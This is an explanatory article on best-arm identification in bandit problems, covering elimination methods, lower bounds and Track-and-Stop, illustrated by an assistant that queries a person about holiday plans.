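# Best-arm identification and transductive bandit designs as models of goal-directed querying

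## What is best-arm identification, and how does it model asking questions for a purpose?

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest average value, when the only way to learn about them is to take noisy measurements one at a time. Statisticians have worked on versions of it since the 1950s, and machine learning researchers also study it. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler usually aims to win money, but in best-arm identification all that matters is whether the gambler names the best machine at the end and how many pulls that took.

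Suppose a software assistant has to book one of ten holiday plans for a person. It can show the person any plan and ask for a score from 0 to 10. The same plan might get a 6 on a tired evening and an 8 the next morning, so a single score is an unreliable guide to the plan's average. The assistant should book the plan that the person would rate highest on average, while asking for as few scores as possible.

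Each plan is an *option* that the assistant may choose at the end (most of the literature calls it an arm). A *query* is any question or measurement that returns a noisy answer, such as asking for a plan's score. *Noise* is the part of the answer that changes when the same query is repeated, and an option's *mean value* is the average score it would get over endless repetitions. In this simplest setting, each query is about one option, so the queries and options are the same. Suppose the ten mean values are 7, 6.5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. An option's *gap*, written Δ, is the best mean value minus its own, so the gap is 0.5 for the runner-up and 5 for the worst plan. An *instance* of the problem is one particular list of mean values.

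The gaps largely determine how hard an instance is. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the assistant needs about 22 answers on each of the top two plans for the better one to have the higher average 95% of the time. One answer on each is enough to tell the best plan from the worst, with about a one in 5,000 chance of a mistake. But the assistant doesn't know the gaps when it starts, so it can't calculate in advance how many questions to ask.

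We can ask for a guarantee that holds whatever the gaps are. A procedure is *δ-correct* if it names the best option with probability at least 1−δ on every instance in a stated class, usually all instances with a single best option. With δ = 0.05, the probability of error is at most one in twenty. Requiring this on every instance rules out an assistant that always books plan 3, since it is right only when plan 3 is best. The *sample complexity* of a procedure is the number of queries it makes before it stops, usually given as an expectation because the number depends on the answers. In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the user sets δ and wants as few queries as possible. In the *fixed-budget* setting, the user sets the number of queries, say forty, and wants the smallest probability of error.

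### Choosing, stopping and recommending

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) formally sets out the three parts of any procedure for this task. A sampling rule uses the answers so far to determine the next query, a stopping rule determines when the questioning ends, and a recommendation rule then selects an option. With a fixed budget, the questioning simply stops when the budget is used up.

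*Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, by Jamieson and Nowak, reviews some procedures similar to this simple one. The assistant asks about each of the ten plans in turn, and after each round it computes every plan's average score and a margin of error. It stops once the leading plan's average minus its margin exceeds every rival's average plus that rival's margin, and it recommends the leader. If the margins are wide enough that, with probability 1−δ, all ten true means stay inside them at every round, then with that probability the assistant can't stop on the wrong plan, so the procedure is δ-correct. The margins have to be wider than the textbook ones because the assistant checks them after every round, and each check is another chance for a true mean to fall outside its margin.

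Taking turns is wasteful, though, because the plan worth 2 gets as many questions as the plan worth 6.5. A procedure's *design* (or allocation), written λ, is the set of proportions in which it asks the available queries. Taking turns is the design that gives each plan a tenth of the questions, and much of the theory is about better designs.

A δ-correct procedure has difficulty stopping when two options are nearly tied. The probability that it has stopped and named option 1 by any given deadline varies continuously with the options' mean values, at least for ordinary kinds of noise. That probability is at most δ whenever option 2 is better, however slightly, so it is also at most δ at an exact tie. The same holds for naming option 2. The procedure therefore stops with probability at most 2δ at a tie, and otherwise keeps asking forever. This is an awkward property in an assistant, because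 it asks the most questions when the person would be equally happy with either plan.

### Why finding the best differs from earning reward

Most bandit research scores a learner by its *cumulative regret*, the sum of the gaps of all the options it tries while learning. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two cases. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream can test them before it sells anything, so only the quality of the formula it finally sells matters. The measure is then *simple regret*, the gap of the one option the learner recommends.

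The two measures favor different questions. In the holiday example, asking about each of the ten plans once adds 24.5 points of cumulative regret, while asking about the best plan ten times adds none. But with those ten questions, the assistant would learn a lot about one plan and nothing about whether another is better.

A learner that keeps cumulative regret as low as possible tries each inferior option only about log n times in n rounds. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this puts a floor under simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, condenses their result into one inequality: simple regret is at least exp(−C × cumulative regret), for some constant C > 0. If cumulative regret grows like log n, simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of 1/n. Asking about all options equally often makes it shrink exponentially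 in n. (The theorem covers three or more options with yes/no answers, and the floor holds for at least one ordering of the options.)

A numerical example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the best of ten options has a 50% chance of a "yes" each time, but happens to get only "no" answers. A learner that avoids regret will judge it a bad option and try it only roughly log n times in n questions. For n = 1,000, with the constant in front of the logarithm set to one, that is about seven tries, and the probability of seven straight "no" answers is 1 in 128. The learner then has no grounds for recommending the option. If it had asked about all ten equally often, the same failure would require a hundred "no" answers in a row, which has a probability below one in 10³⁰.

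Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method that companies use to test website designs, has the same weakness. It estimates the probability that each option is the best and tries options in proportion to those probabilities. Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, points out that once one option reaches 95%, the method tries the others only about once in twenty rounds, so it takes very long to get from 95% to 99%. In the holiday example, only about five of the next hundred questions would be about the nine rivals combined. Russo proposes a variant that regularly tries a second candidate.

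The conflict is smaller in practice than the theorem might suggest. Bubeck and colleagues stress that their bound is about large numbers of rounds. For small and moderate numbers, some methods designed for low cumulative regret recommended better options than equal questioning did. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, put both aims into one model, in which an experimenter tests treatments on some people and then gives everyone else the winner. They found that the experiment can often be much shorter with almost no increase in total regret, mainly by lowering the share of trials that goes to the apparent best option. Their theory assumes a very large population (their opening simulation has 100 million people), and they warn against applying it where the population is small or the treatments barely differ.

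The right measure for the assistant depends on how its queries affect the person. If it only asks for scores, a question about a bad plan takes as much of the person's time as a question about a good one, so counting questions is right. If it learned by sending the person on the holidays, testing a bad plan would mean a bad holiday, much as testing a bad treatment in the medical trial means worse care for a patient. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) studies this mixed case, in which the learner must still identify the best option reliably, but each query carries a penalty that depends on how bad the tested option is.

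### Where the problem came from

The problem grew out of farm and drug trials. Statisticians could test whether several grains had the same mean yield, and when a test rejected that, they wanted to know which grain was best. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, credit Edward Paulson with first raising this question, in 1949. Robert Bechhofer made the problem workable in 1954 by dealing with near-ties. The user chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, ε, and the procedure only has to find the best option when every rival is more than ε worse. Bechhofer called this margin the indifference zone. When some rivals lie inside the zone, a procedure can satisfy Bechhofer's condition and still fail to pick an option within ε of the best as reliably as one would like, and Hong and colleagues cite examples.

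Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted as Chernoff, 1992) approached the problem through hypothesis testing. It opens with a scientist who starts out ignorant, runs tentative experiments and becomes more definite as data come in. Chernoff let the experimenter choose each experiment in light of earlier results and stop at any time. His procedure was optimal in the limit where the loss from taking a measurement becomes very small compared with the loss from a wrong conclusion, provided the world could be in only finitely many states. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the result to infinitely many states, which is necessary when mean values can be any number. Looking back in 1975, as Russo recounts, Chernoff complained that such designs, which rely on current estimates, give as much weight to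 an estimate from a few observations as to one from many.

The subject continued in statistics under the name *ranking and selection*, and from the 1990s in computer simulation, where samples were easy to generate and could be drawn one at a time. In 1964 Paulson had already added elimination, which drops an option as soon as it is clearly inferior and keeps sampling the rest. Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues brought elimination to machine learning in 2002. According to Russo, sampling k options equally takes on the order of (k/ε²) log(k/δ) queries to meet Bechhofer's guarantee. Even-Dar and colleagues' method needs only (k/ε²) log(1/δ) on average when the noise is bounded, and it guarantees an option within ε of the best on every instance. In 2004 Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis showed that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor on the hardest instances.

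### From slot machines to a person's preferences

The holiday assistant already shows how the model carries over to questions for people. The correspondence is as follows.

| Bandit model | An agent that asks a person |
|---|---|
| Query | A question to the person |
| Noise | Whatever makes the same person answer differently another time |
| Reward parameter θ | What the person values |
| Option | Something the agent might do |
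| Recommendation | What the agent then does |

Each option's mean value is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and hours of travel. The *reward parameter* θ is the unknown vector of weights in that sum. When options have no features in common, θ is the list of their mean values.

A small example from Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the purpose does to the questions. A robot collects food for a person in a small grid with walls, and it has only four moves. It doesn't know what the person likes, but it can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two foods can't affect the choice. The robot needs two questions, about the apple and the corn, where a method that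 tries to learn all the ratings equally well would ask four. It ends up with no idea of how the person feels about pears. (The questions here concern foods while the options are routes, so queries and options have come apart. This is the *transductive* form of the problem.)

Much work on learning preferences aims to learn them in full. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), for instance, has a person pick a favourite from each set of robot movements, and chooses the sets to find the person's whole reward parameter in as few questions as possible. A learner that only has to choose the best option may not need to know the whole parameter. In *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) derived the ideal way to allocate queries when the options' values depend on a shared parameter θ. This allocation makes the estimate of θ more precise only along the differences between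 the best option and the others, and most where the gap in value is small.

These methods rest on assumptions that fit people less well than slot machines. The basic model assumes that the list of options is known. If the best holiday is an eleventh plan that nobody drafted, a δ-correct assistant will reliably find only the best of the ten it was given. The model also assumes that θ is stable. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), which applies these methods to comparing AI models, notes that standard algorithms assume an option's distribution stays the same however often one samples it. A person who has scored the same two plans 22 times each may well have changed their mind or stopped paying attention.

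Independent noise is probably the most worrying assumption, because the margins of error depend on it. Suppose each score a person gives a plan contains independent noise with variance σ², plus a misjudgement that is fixed for that plan but varies between plans with variance s². The average of n answers then has an error variance of s² + σ²/n. Repeating the question reduces only the second term. If good photographs lead the person to overrate the runner-up by 0.7 points every time, its scores will average 7.2, compared with 7 for the best plan, and further answers will make the assistant more confident in the wrong plan.

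## How many fewer questions does finding the best option take than estimating them all?

The food-collecting robot needed two questions, compared with four for full estimation. To see how large this reduction can get when an answer about one option gives no information about the others, suppose a travel company wants to know which of ten holiday plans the largest share of its customers would book. Each query shows one plan to a randomly chosen customer, who answers yes or no. Unknown to the company, 60% of customers would book the best plan, 50% would book one rival, and 10% would book each of the other eight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rival's gap is 0.1 and the other eight gaps are 0.5.

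### The cost of estimating everything

The company could measure all ten shares precisely enough to separate the top two. Write Δmin for the smallest gap, here 0.1. If all ten averages land within 0.05 of the true shares, the best plan must have the highest average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for answers between 0 and 1, the average of m answers is off by a or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2a²m). All ten averages have to be right at once, so the company can allow each of them an error probability of only δ/10. With K options in place of ten, setting a = Δmin/2 and solving for m gives

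m = (2/Δmin²) · ln(2K/δ) queries per option.

For δ = 0.05 that is about 1,200 customers per plan and 12,000 altogether. In general, the total number of questions is of order K/Δmin² times a logarithm.

About 9,600 of those customers answer questions about the eight plans that few people want. The company learns each of these plans' shares to within five percentage points, but it only needs to know that they are below 35% and that the best plan's share is above 35%. Learning that takes 48 customers per plan, according to the formula with 0.5 in place of Δmin.

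### Successive elimination

The company doesn't know in advance which plans need only 48 customers. *Successive elimination* finds out along the way. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the procedure, which works as follows (with a slightly narrower margin than theirs):

1. Ask one customer about each plan still in the running. This is one round.
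2. After round t, compute each remaining plan's average and the margin α = √( ln(4Kt²/δ) / 2t ), which is the same for all of them.
3. Drop every plan whose average is at least 2α below the highest average.
4. Recommend the last plan left. If there are several, start another round.

The t² inside the logarithm widens the margins enough to allow a check after every round. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given plan's average is outside its margin after round t with probability at most δ/(2Kt²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to about 1.64, the probability that this ever happens is at most about 0.82δ/K for a given plan, and below δ for any of the K plans. As long as it doesn't happen, the best plan's average can't fall 2α behind another's, so the best plan is never eliminated. The procedure is therefore δ-correct, and it needs no information about the gaps.

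The cost follows from asking when an inferior plan must go. Take a plan with gap Δ. The best plan's average is at most α too low and this plan's average at most α too high, so the difference between them is at least Δ − 2α. That reaches 2α once α has shrunk to Δ/4, which happens when t is about (8/Δ²) · ln(4Kt²/δ). An inferior plan therefore uses up a number of queries proportional to 1/Δ², times a logarithm. Adding these up over the inferior options gives the quantity that the literature calls H:

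H = the sum of 1/Δ² over all inferior options.

Many later methods work in phases and allow less error in each successive phase, but the reasoning is the same. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) uses as its baseline a version that drops an option by the time the allowed error falls below a fixed multiple of that option's gap.

H leaves out the queries spent on the best option itself. Successive elimination keeps querying the best option until it eliminates the runner-up, which adds another 1/Δmin². This at most doubles the total, so it doesn't affect theorems stated up to constant factors, but it makes a visible difference with ten options.

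| Gaps of the nine inferior options | Estimating all (K/Δmin²) | H | H plus the best option's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.1, eight of 0.5 | 1,000 | 132 | 232 |
| Nine of 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| The assistant's ten holiday plans, with scores rescaled to 0–1 | 4,000 | 589 | 989 |

(All the entries still need multiplying by a constant and a logarithm.) In the travel company's case, H = 100 + 32 = 132, which suggests that finding the best plan takes less than a seventh as many queries as estimating them all. Counting the queries about the best plan itself raises this to about a quarter. If all nine rivals have a gap of 0.1, then H = 900, and finding the best plan takes almost as many queries as estimating them all. Once the queries about the best plan are counted, there is no reduction at all, because no plan can be dropped before the end.

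Elimination's advantage looks smaller once the constants are filled in. If the averages stay near the true shares, the company drops a plan roughly when 2α falls to that plan's gap. For δ = 0.05, this happens after about 130 rounds for the eight unpopular plans and about 4,700 rounds for the runner-up, so the company asks around 10,500 customers. Taking turns among all ten plans with the same margins would require about 47,000 customers, but the estimation plan above needed only 12,000. There, the company knew that the smallest gap was 0.1, so it could fix the number of queries in advance and check the averages once. In this example, not knowing the gaps adds almost as many queries as elimination removes, although narrower margins than these exist.

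### When the saving is large

Elimination always keeps two options until the end, so it needs at least 2/Δmin² questions, again leaving out logarithms. Equal sampling needs K/Δmin², so elimination can reduce the number of questions by at most a factor of K/2. With ten options that limit is five, and the travel company's factor of four is already close to it. A large reduction requires many options, most of them clearly worse than the best.

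Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many*, studied how the saving grows with the number of options. Their motivation was problems such as virus experiments on thousands of cell strains, where researchers often measure every strain the same number of times. In their model, the best option has n rivals, and the gap between its mean and that of the i-th closest rival is (i/n)^α. All the gaps are equal when α = 0, and a larger α puts more rivals close to the best option.

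With 10,000 rivals and α = 1/4, the closest rival has a gap of 0.1 and the furthest a gap of 1. H is about 20,000, or two queries per option before the logarithmic factor. Equal sampling has to give every option the 100 queries that the closest rival needs, about a million in all, which is fifty times as many. For α just under one half, Jamieson and colleagues found that an adaptive procedure (one that uses earlier answers to choose the next query) needs a number of queries proportional to n, while equal sampling needs about n^1.98. At α = 0, the adaptive procedure's advantage shrinks to a factor of log n.

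*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proved that H also limits every other δ-correct procedure: under mild conditions on the mean values, the expected number of queries is at least of order H·log(1/δ). *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) gave a bound with explicit constants for normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The expected number of queries, averaged over all the orders in which the options might be listed, is at least 2H·kl(1−δ, δ), where kl measures how different two yes/no probabilities are. For δ = 0.05, kl(1−δ, δ) is 2.65, so every δ-correct procedure needs at least 700 queries on average with one close rival (H = 132) and at least 4,770 with nine.

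So the number of questions saved by looking only for the best option depends on how the options' values are spread out, which the learner can't know beforehand. An assistant that starts from every holiday on a booking site can probably eliminate thousands of them easily. If someone has already cut the list to ten plans that would all suit the person, the problem is more like the one with nine close rivals, and finding the favourite takes about as many questions as scoring them all.

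### The worst case

If near-ties are acceptable, the learner only has to name an option within ε of the best, with probability at least 1−δ, and a single bound on the number of questions can cover all instances. Estimating all K values to within ε takes on the order of (K/ε²)·log(K/δ) questions. The logarithm includes K because all the estimates must be right at the same time. With 1,000 options and a 1% chance of error on each, about ten estimates would be wrong.

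Choosing one option doesn't require every estimate to be right, and *median elimination*, also from Even-Dar and colleagues, makes use of this. In each round it asks about every remaining option equally often, then drops the half with the lowest averages. A round succeeds if the best option, or one almost as good, is in the upper half. For a round to fail, either the best option must get an unluckily low average or about half of the remaining options must be clearly worse than it and still get higher averages. Either is unlikely even if a fair number of individual averages are badly off.

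The accuracy requirements tighten as options are eliminated. The first round may lose up to ε/4 of value with error probability δ/2, and each later round has three quarters of the previous round's tolerance and half its error probability. The tolerances add up to ε and the error probabilities to δ. Each remaining option needs 16/9 as many queries as in the round before, but there are half as many options, so the number of queries per round falls by a factor of 8/9 (apart from a slowly growing logarithm). The total number of queries is therefore of order (K/ε²)·log(1/δ), with no K in the logarithm.

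Mannor and Tsitsiklis's hard instance shows why no procedure can improve on that order. One option is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. A reliable learner has to rule out, for each of the others, the possibility that it is actually better still, and this takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² questions per option.

The guaranteed saving over full estimation is therefore only the difference between log(K/δ) and log(1/δ). The difference is real, at least for queries fixed in advance. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) proves this for a closely related problem, in which a learner must find out whether any of K hidden bits is a 1 and each reading may be wrong. A learner that fixes all its readings beforehand needs on the order of K·log K of them.

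Median elimination's logarithmic saving over equal sampling does not show up at realistic numbers of options. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020) calculated in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* that, because median elimination has such large constants, equal sampling needs fewer queries whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 options. In simulations, Jamieson and Nowak found that a theoretically optimal method with median elimination as a subroutine barely did better than sampling the options in turn with a good stopping rule.

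Hassidim and colleagues wanted to find the true constant, because the best upper and lower bounds known at the time differed by a factor of more than 300,000. Their method drops options much faster than median elimination. With δ = 0.05 and a very large number of options, a round keeps only slightly more than the top 5%. The next round can then query each remaining option more times, and nearly all the queries happen in the first round. A refinement uses almost all of the tolerance ε to avoid dropping the best option when its average is low by chance. This leaves more of the other options with misleadingly high averages, but they do little harm as long as they make up a small share of the options.

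For small δ and more than 1/δ options, the number of questions needed to find a near-best option approaches (K/2ε²)·ln(1/δ). Hassidim and colleagues proved that no elimination procedure, meaning one that never returns to an option it has dropped, can use fewer in the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner would need the same number to estimate each option's value separately to within ε with error probability δ, in which case a fraction δ of the estimates may be wrong.

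Getting all the estimates right takes (K/2ε²)·ln(2K/δ) questions, by the same inequality. For a million options and δ = 0.01, that is about four times as many as finding the best option takes. Even this saving comes from a formula for the limit, and Hassidim and colleagues' algorithms use equal sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 options. The worst-case theory offers almost no saving for lists as long as those a person or a company usually chooses from.

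### When any good option will do

Accepting near-ties also saves queries on ordinary instances. Even-Dar and colleagues describe a version of successive elimination that stops early if each of the k remaining options has been queried on the order of (1/ε²)·log(k/δ) times, and recommends the one with the highest average. Inferior options outside the tolerance ε still take about 1/Δ² queries each, but those within it, including the best, take only about 1/ε². Suppose the travel company accepts any plan within 0.2 of the best. Leaving out logarithms, the number of queries it needs falls from 232 to 50 + 32 = 82 with one close rival, and from 1,000 to 250 with nine. The rule also solves the problem of ties, since the company no longer has to keep asking about two plans that customers like equally.

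The company still has to ask about every plan. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) argues that this requirement conflicts with common sense when many options are good. If 200 of 1,000 plans are good enough, 14 plans drawn at random include at least one of them with probability above 95%. A learner could compare those 14 and ignore the other 986. In general, if m of n options are within ε of the best, the number of queries needed to find one should grow with n/m instead of n.

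But such a learner can't prove it has succeeded. One of the 986 plans outside the sample might be far better than any in it, and "within ε of the best" is a claim about all 1,000. A procedure that stops and guarantees its answer must therefore query every option at least once. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson drop the guarantee. Their learner always has a current recommendation, and they count the queries until its recommendations are good and stay good, even though the learner can't tell when that has happened.

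In a simulation based on a *New Yorker* caption contest, with 9,061 captions that readers had voted funny or unfunny, their method settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB over a wide range of tolerances. LUCB is a standard method that repeatedly queries the current leader and its strongest rival. It can certify its answer, but it needed several million votes to guarantee a caption within about 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1.

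An agent can also save queries by showing a person a shortlist instead of a single option. In *On the Problem of Best Arm Retention*, Chen, He and Zhang (2025) ask how many queries it takes to keep m of n options so that, with probability at least 1−δ, at least one of those kept is within ε of the best. Their method picks n − m + 1 options at random, finds a near-best one among them, and keeps it along with all the untested options. To cut ten plans to five, the agent would test six and keep the winner and the four untested plans, though the person may find it odd to be shown plans that were never tested. When the shortlist leaves out a sizeable share of the options, no method can reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor.

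If the person will accept any plan worth more than 5.5 out of 10, the assistant can establish that one plan passes without knowing anything about the others. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson show that when m of n options are above such a threshold, finding k of them takes a number of queries that grows with k·n/m. Here the learner can also verify that each option it returns is above the threshold. In a simulation based on a fruit-fly experiment with 13,071 genes, their method found genes above the threshold much sooner than a method designed to find nearly all of them.

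In the original holiday example, three of the ten plans are worth more than 5.5. If the assistant takes the plans in random order, it has to try 2.75 plans on average to reach one of these. A plan is now harder to judge the closer its value is to 5.5. The assistant no longer has to distinguish the runner-up, worth 6.5, from the best plan, but the two plans worth 5 take more questions to reject than before, because they are only half a point below the threshold and were two points below the best plan. If the assistant had to finish judging each plan before starting the next, it could get stuck forever on a plan worth exactly 5.5, so it has to spread its questions over several plans at a time.

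## What is the smallest number of questions that can suffice?

Elimination needs fewer questions than full estimation, but a better procedure might need fewer still. A lower bound gives a minimum number of questions for every procedure, including those nobody has invented. In the fixed-confidence setting, the bound follows from the requirement that a δ-correct procedure be right with probability at least 1 − δ on every instance. Before it selects option 1, it must therefore have enough evidence to reject every *alternative instance*, meaning every list of mean values that would make some other option best.

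### How much evidence a choice needs

Let μ be the true list of mean values and μ′ an alternative instance. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's likelihood under μ to its likelihood under μ′ measures how strongly the answer favors μ. On average, an answer about option a adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ_a, μ′_a) to the evidence for μ. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, this divergence equals (μ_a − μ′_a)²/(2σ²). An option with the same mean in both instances adds nothing, because its answers are equally likely under both.

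A δ-correct procedure names option 1 with probability at least 1−δ under μ, and with probability at most δ under μ′. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that a procedure can behave this differently on two instances only if its queries distinguish them well enough:

sum over options a of E[N_a] · KL(μ_a, μ′_a) ≥ kl(1−δ, δ),

where E[N_a] is the expected number of queries about option a. The right-hand side, which also appeared in the bound on H, equals (1−2δ)·ln((1−δ)/δ). It is 2.65 for δ = 0.05 and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small. The inequality rests on a general fact about data, which is that summarizing them can't make two hypotheses easier to tell apart. The final recommendation is a summary of all the answers, so the answers must separate the two instances at least as well as the recommendation does. Statisticians call this a *change-of-measure* argument, because it follows one procedure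 from one probability distribution to another.

### Two options

In the simplest case, two options have a gap of Δ and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One alternative raises the worse option by Δ, to just above the better one. Each answer about the worse option then provides Δ²/2 of evidence, so the procedure needs at least 2 × 2.65/Δ² answers about it. The same minimum applies to the better option, because another alternative lowers that option instead. With Δ = 0.1, the minimum is 530 queries for each option, or 1,060 in total.

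An alternative that is harder to reject moves both options very slightly past the midpoint between them. Each option moves by only Δ/2, so each answer provides only Δ²/8 of evidence, whichever option it is about. The procedure therefore needs at least (8/Δ²) × 2.65 queries, or 2,120 for a gap of 0.1. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that asking about both options equally often, with a suitable stopping rule, achieves the factor 8/Δ² as δ goes to zero.

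The lower bound is higher than the result of an ordinary sample-size calculation. With a gap of 0.5, about 22 answers on each plan, or 44 in total, give the better plan the higher average 95% of the time, but the lower bound is 85 queries. It is higher because a δ-correct procedure must also be reliable when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 0.05, 22 answers on each plan would identify the better one only 57% of the time.

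Prior knowledge can reduce the number of queries needed by ruling out alternatives. If the learner knew both mean values but not which option had which, the only alternative would be the one that swaps them. Each answer would then provide Δ²/2 of evidence, and the bound would fall from 2,120 queries to 530.

Each option should get questions in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers, so the noisier option gets more. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the factor is 18/Δ² for the best split and 20/Δ² for an equal one. An equal split never needs more than twice as many questions as the best one.

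### The characteristic time

With more than two options, the learner has to guard against many alternatives at once, and queries that help against one may be useless against another. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, combined all these requirements in one formula:

1/T* = max over designs λ of the min over alternatives μ′ of Σ λ_a · KL(μ_a, μ′_a).

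(They write w for the design and λ for the alternative.) The sum is the average evidence per query against μ′ when the learner asks about the options in proportions λ. The minimum is attained at the alternative that takes longest to reject under this design, and the maximum at the design that makes this longest time as short as possible. T* is the *characteristic time* of the instance, the number of queries per unit of evidence under the best design. Every δ-correct procedure makes at least T* · kl(1−δ, δ) queries in expectation.

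The alternatives that matter each involve only two options. The cheapest way to make option a the best is to move it and option 1 to a common value between their means and leave everything else alone. For normal noise, the evidence per query against that change is

(λ_1 λ_a / (λ_1 + λ_a)) · Δ_a² / 2σ².

Under the best design, this quantity is the same for every rival. If one rival were easier to reject than the others, the learner could do better by moving some of that rival's questions to them. When the noise is normal, the best design also makes λ_1² equal to the sum of λ_a² over all the rivals, and the two conditions together determine the design.

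For the ten holiday plans, if scores have a standard deviation of one point, these conditions give T* ≈ 36. At δ = 0.05, the assistant needs at least 96 questions on average, divided as follows.

| Plan's mean value | Share of the questions | Questions out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44.6% | 43 |
| 6.5 | 44.1% | 42 |
| 6 | 6.3% | 6 |
| The other seven together | 5.0% | 5 |

Asking about each plan in turn would take at least 424 questions. Separating the top two would take 85 even if there were no other plans, so ruling out the other eight adds only 11. The plan worth 2 gets about a fifth of a question on average, because the assistant needs to know so little about it.

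T* is not a simple sum over the options as H is, but for normal noise it lies between one and two times 2σ²(H + 1/Δmin²), where the 1/Δmin² term accounts for queries about the best option. With yes/no answers, the best design can be quite different. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example with three options that get a "yes" 50%, 10% and 2% of the time. The runner-up should receive 42% of the queries and the best option 39%.

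### Track-and-Stop

The best design depends on the true mean values, which are exactly what the learner lacks. Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, *Track-and-Stop*, uses its current estimates in their place. After t queries about K options, it does the following:

1. Estimate each option's mean value by its average so far.
2. Compute the design that would be best if these estimates were exact.
3. If some option has fewer than √t − K/2 answers, ask about the option with the fewest. Otherwise, ask about the option that is furthest behind its share in the computed design.
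4. Stop if the evidence that the leading option beats each rival exceeds a threshold, and recommend the leader.

The forced questions in step 3 protect against misleading early answers. A few of these could make the best option look poor, and the computed design would then assign it almost no further questions that might correct the mistake. Garivier and Kaufmann found that the forced questions rarely helped in simulations, but some cases require them. For example, a version without them can run forever when two runners-up are exactly equal.

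The design keeps changing, and the steps above aim at the latest one. The version in *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) instead adds up all the designs computed so far and asks about the option whose question count is furthest below its total, so a single odd estimate has less influence.

Step 4 is a *likelihood-ratio test*, and it goes back to Chernoff's work of 1959. It compares how likely the answers are under the best-fitting means that put the leader ahead with how likely they are under the best-fitting means that put the rival ahead. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of this ratio is

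Z = (N_1 N_a / (N_1 + N_a)) · (difference between the two averages)² / 2.

This is the expression from the lower bound, with the numbers of answers in place of the proportions and the averages in place of the true means. The procedure thus adds up the evidence that the lower bound requires and stops when it has enough. The lower bound suggests a threshold near ln(1/δ), but the threshold has to be somewhat higher because the procedure tests after every answer. For yes/no answers, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a threshold of ln(2t(K−1)/δ) keeps the error probability below δ, however the procedure chooses its queries.

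They also proved that Track-and-Stop is optimal in the limit. As δ goes to zero, its expected number of queries divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, and no δ-correct procedure can do better. (No comparable benchmark is known when the number of questions is fixed in advance, as Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, explains.)

Simulations with δ = 0.1 show how much of this carries over to ordinary error probabilities. On four options with "yes" rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, Track-and-Stop made 4,052 queries on average, while a standard elimination procedure made 9,590. Most of the difference came from the stopping rule, since elimination with the likelihood-ratio test needed only 4,516. The choice of queries mattered more on a second instance, with one option at 30% and four between 18% and 21%. Track-and-Stop needed 1,406 queries on this instance, and elimination with the same test needed 3,078.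 Elimination has to query the surviving options equally often, but the best design for this instance queries the top option noticeably more often than the runner-up.

The lower bounds for these two instances are about 1,700 and 600 queries. Track-and-Stop used clearly fewer queries than its competitors, but still more than twice the theoretical minimum.

### What the limit hides

T* is the exact answer only when the instance stays fixed and δ becomes extremely small. In the two-option example, the ratio of queries used to the lower bound approaches 1 slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that a threshold of ln(1/δ) + 3 ln ln(1/δ) + 1.5 ln ln(et/2) is safe in this case for δ up to 0.1. With a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a procedure using it stops after roughly 7,700 queries, 3.6 times the lower bound of 2,120, if the averages stay near the true means. At an error probability of one in a trillion,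 the ratio is still about 1.5.

Track-and-Stop's forced exploration also requires the holiday assistant to have about five answers on each plan after 96 questions. That puts about 40 questions on the eight weaker plans, whereas the ideal design, which only someone who already knows the values could use, would put 11 there.

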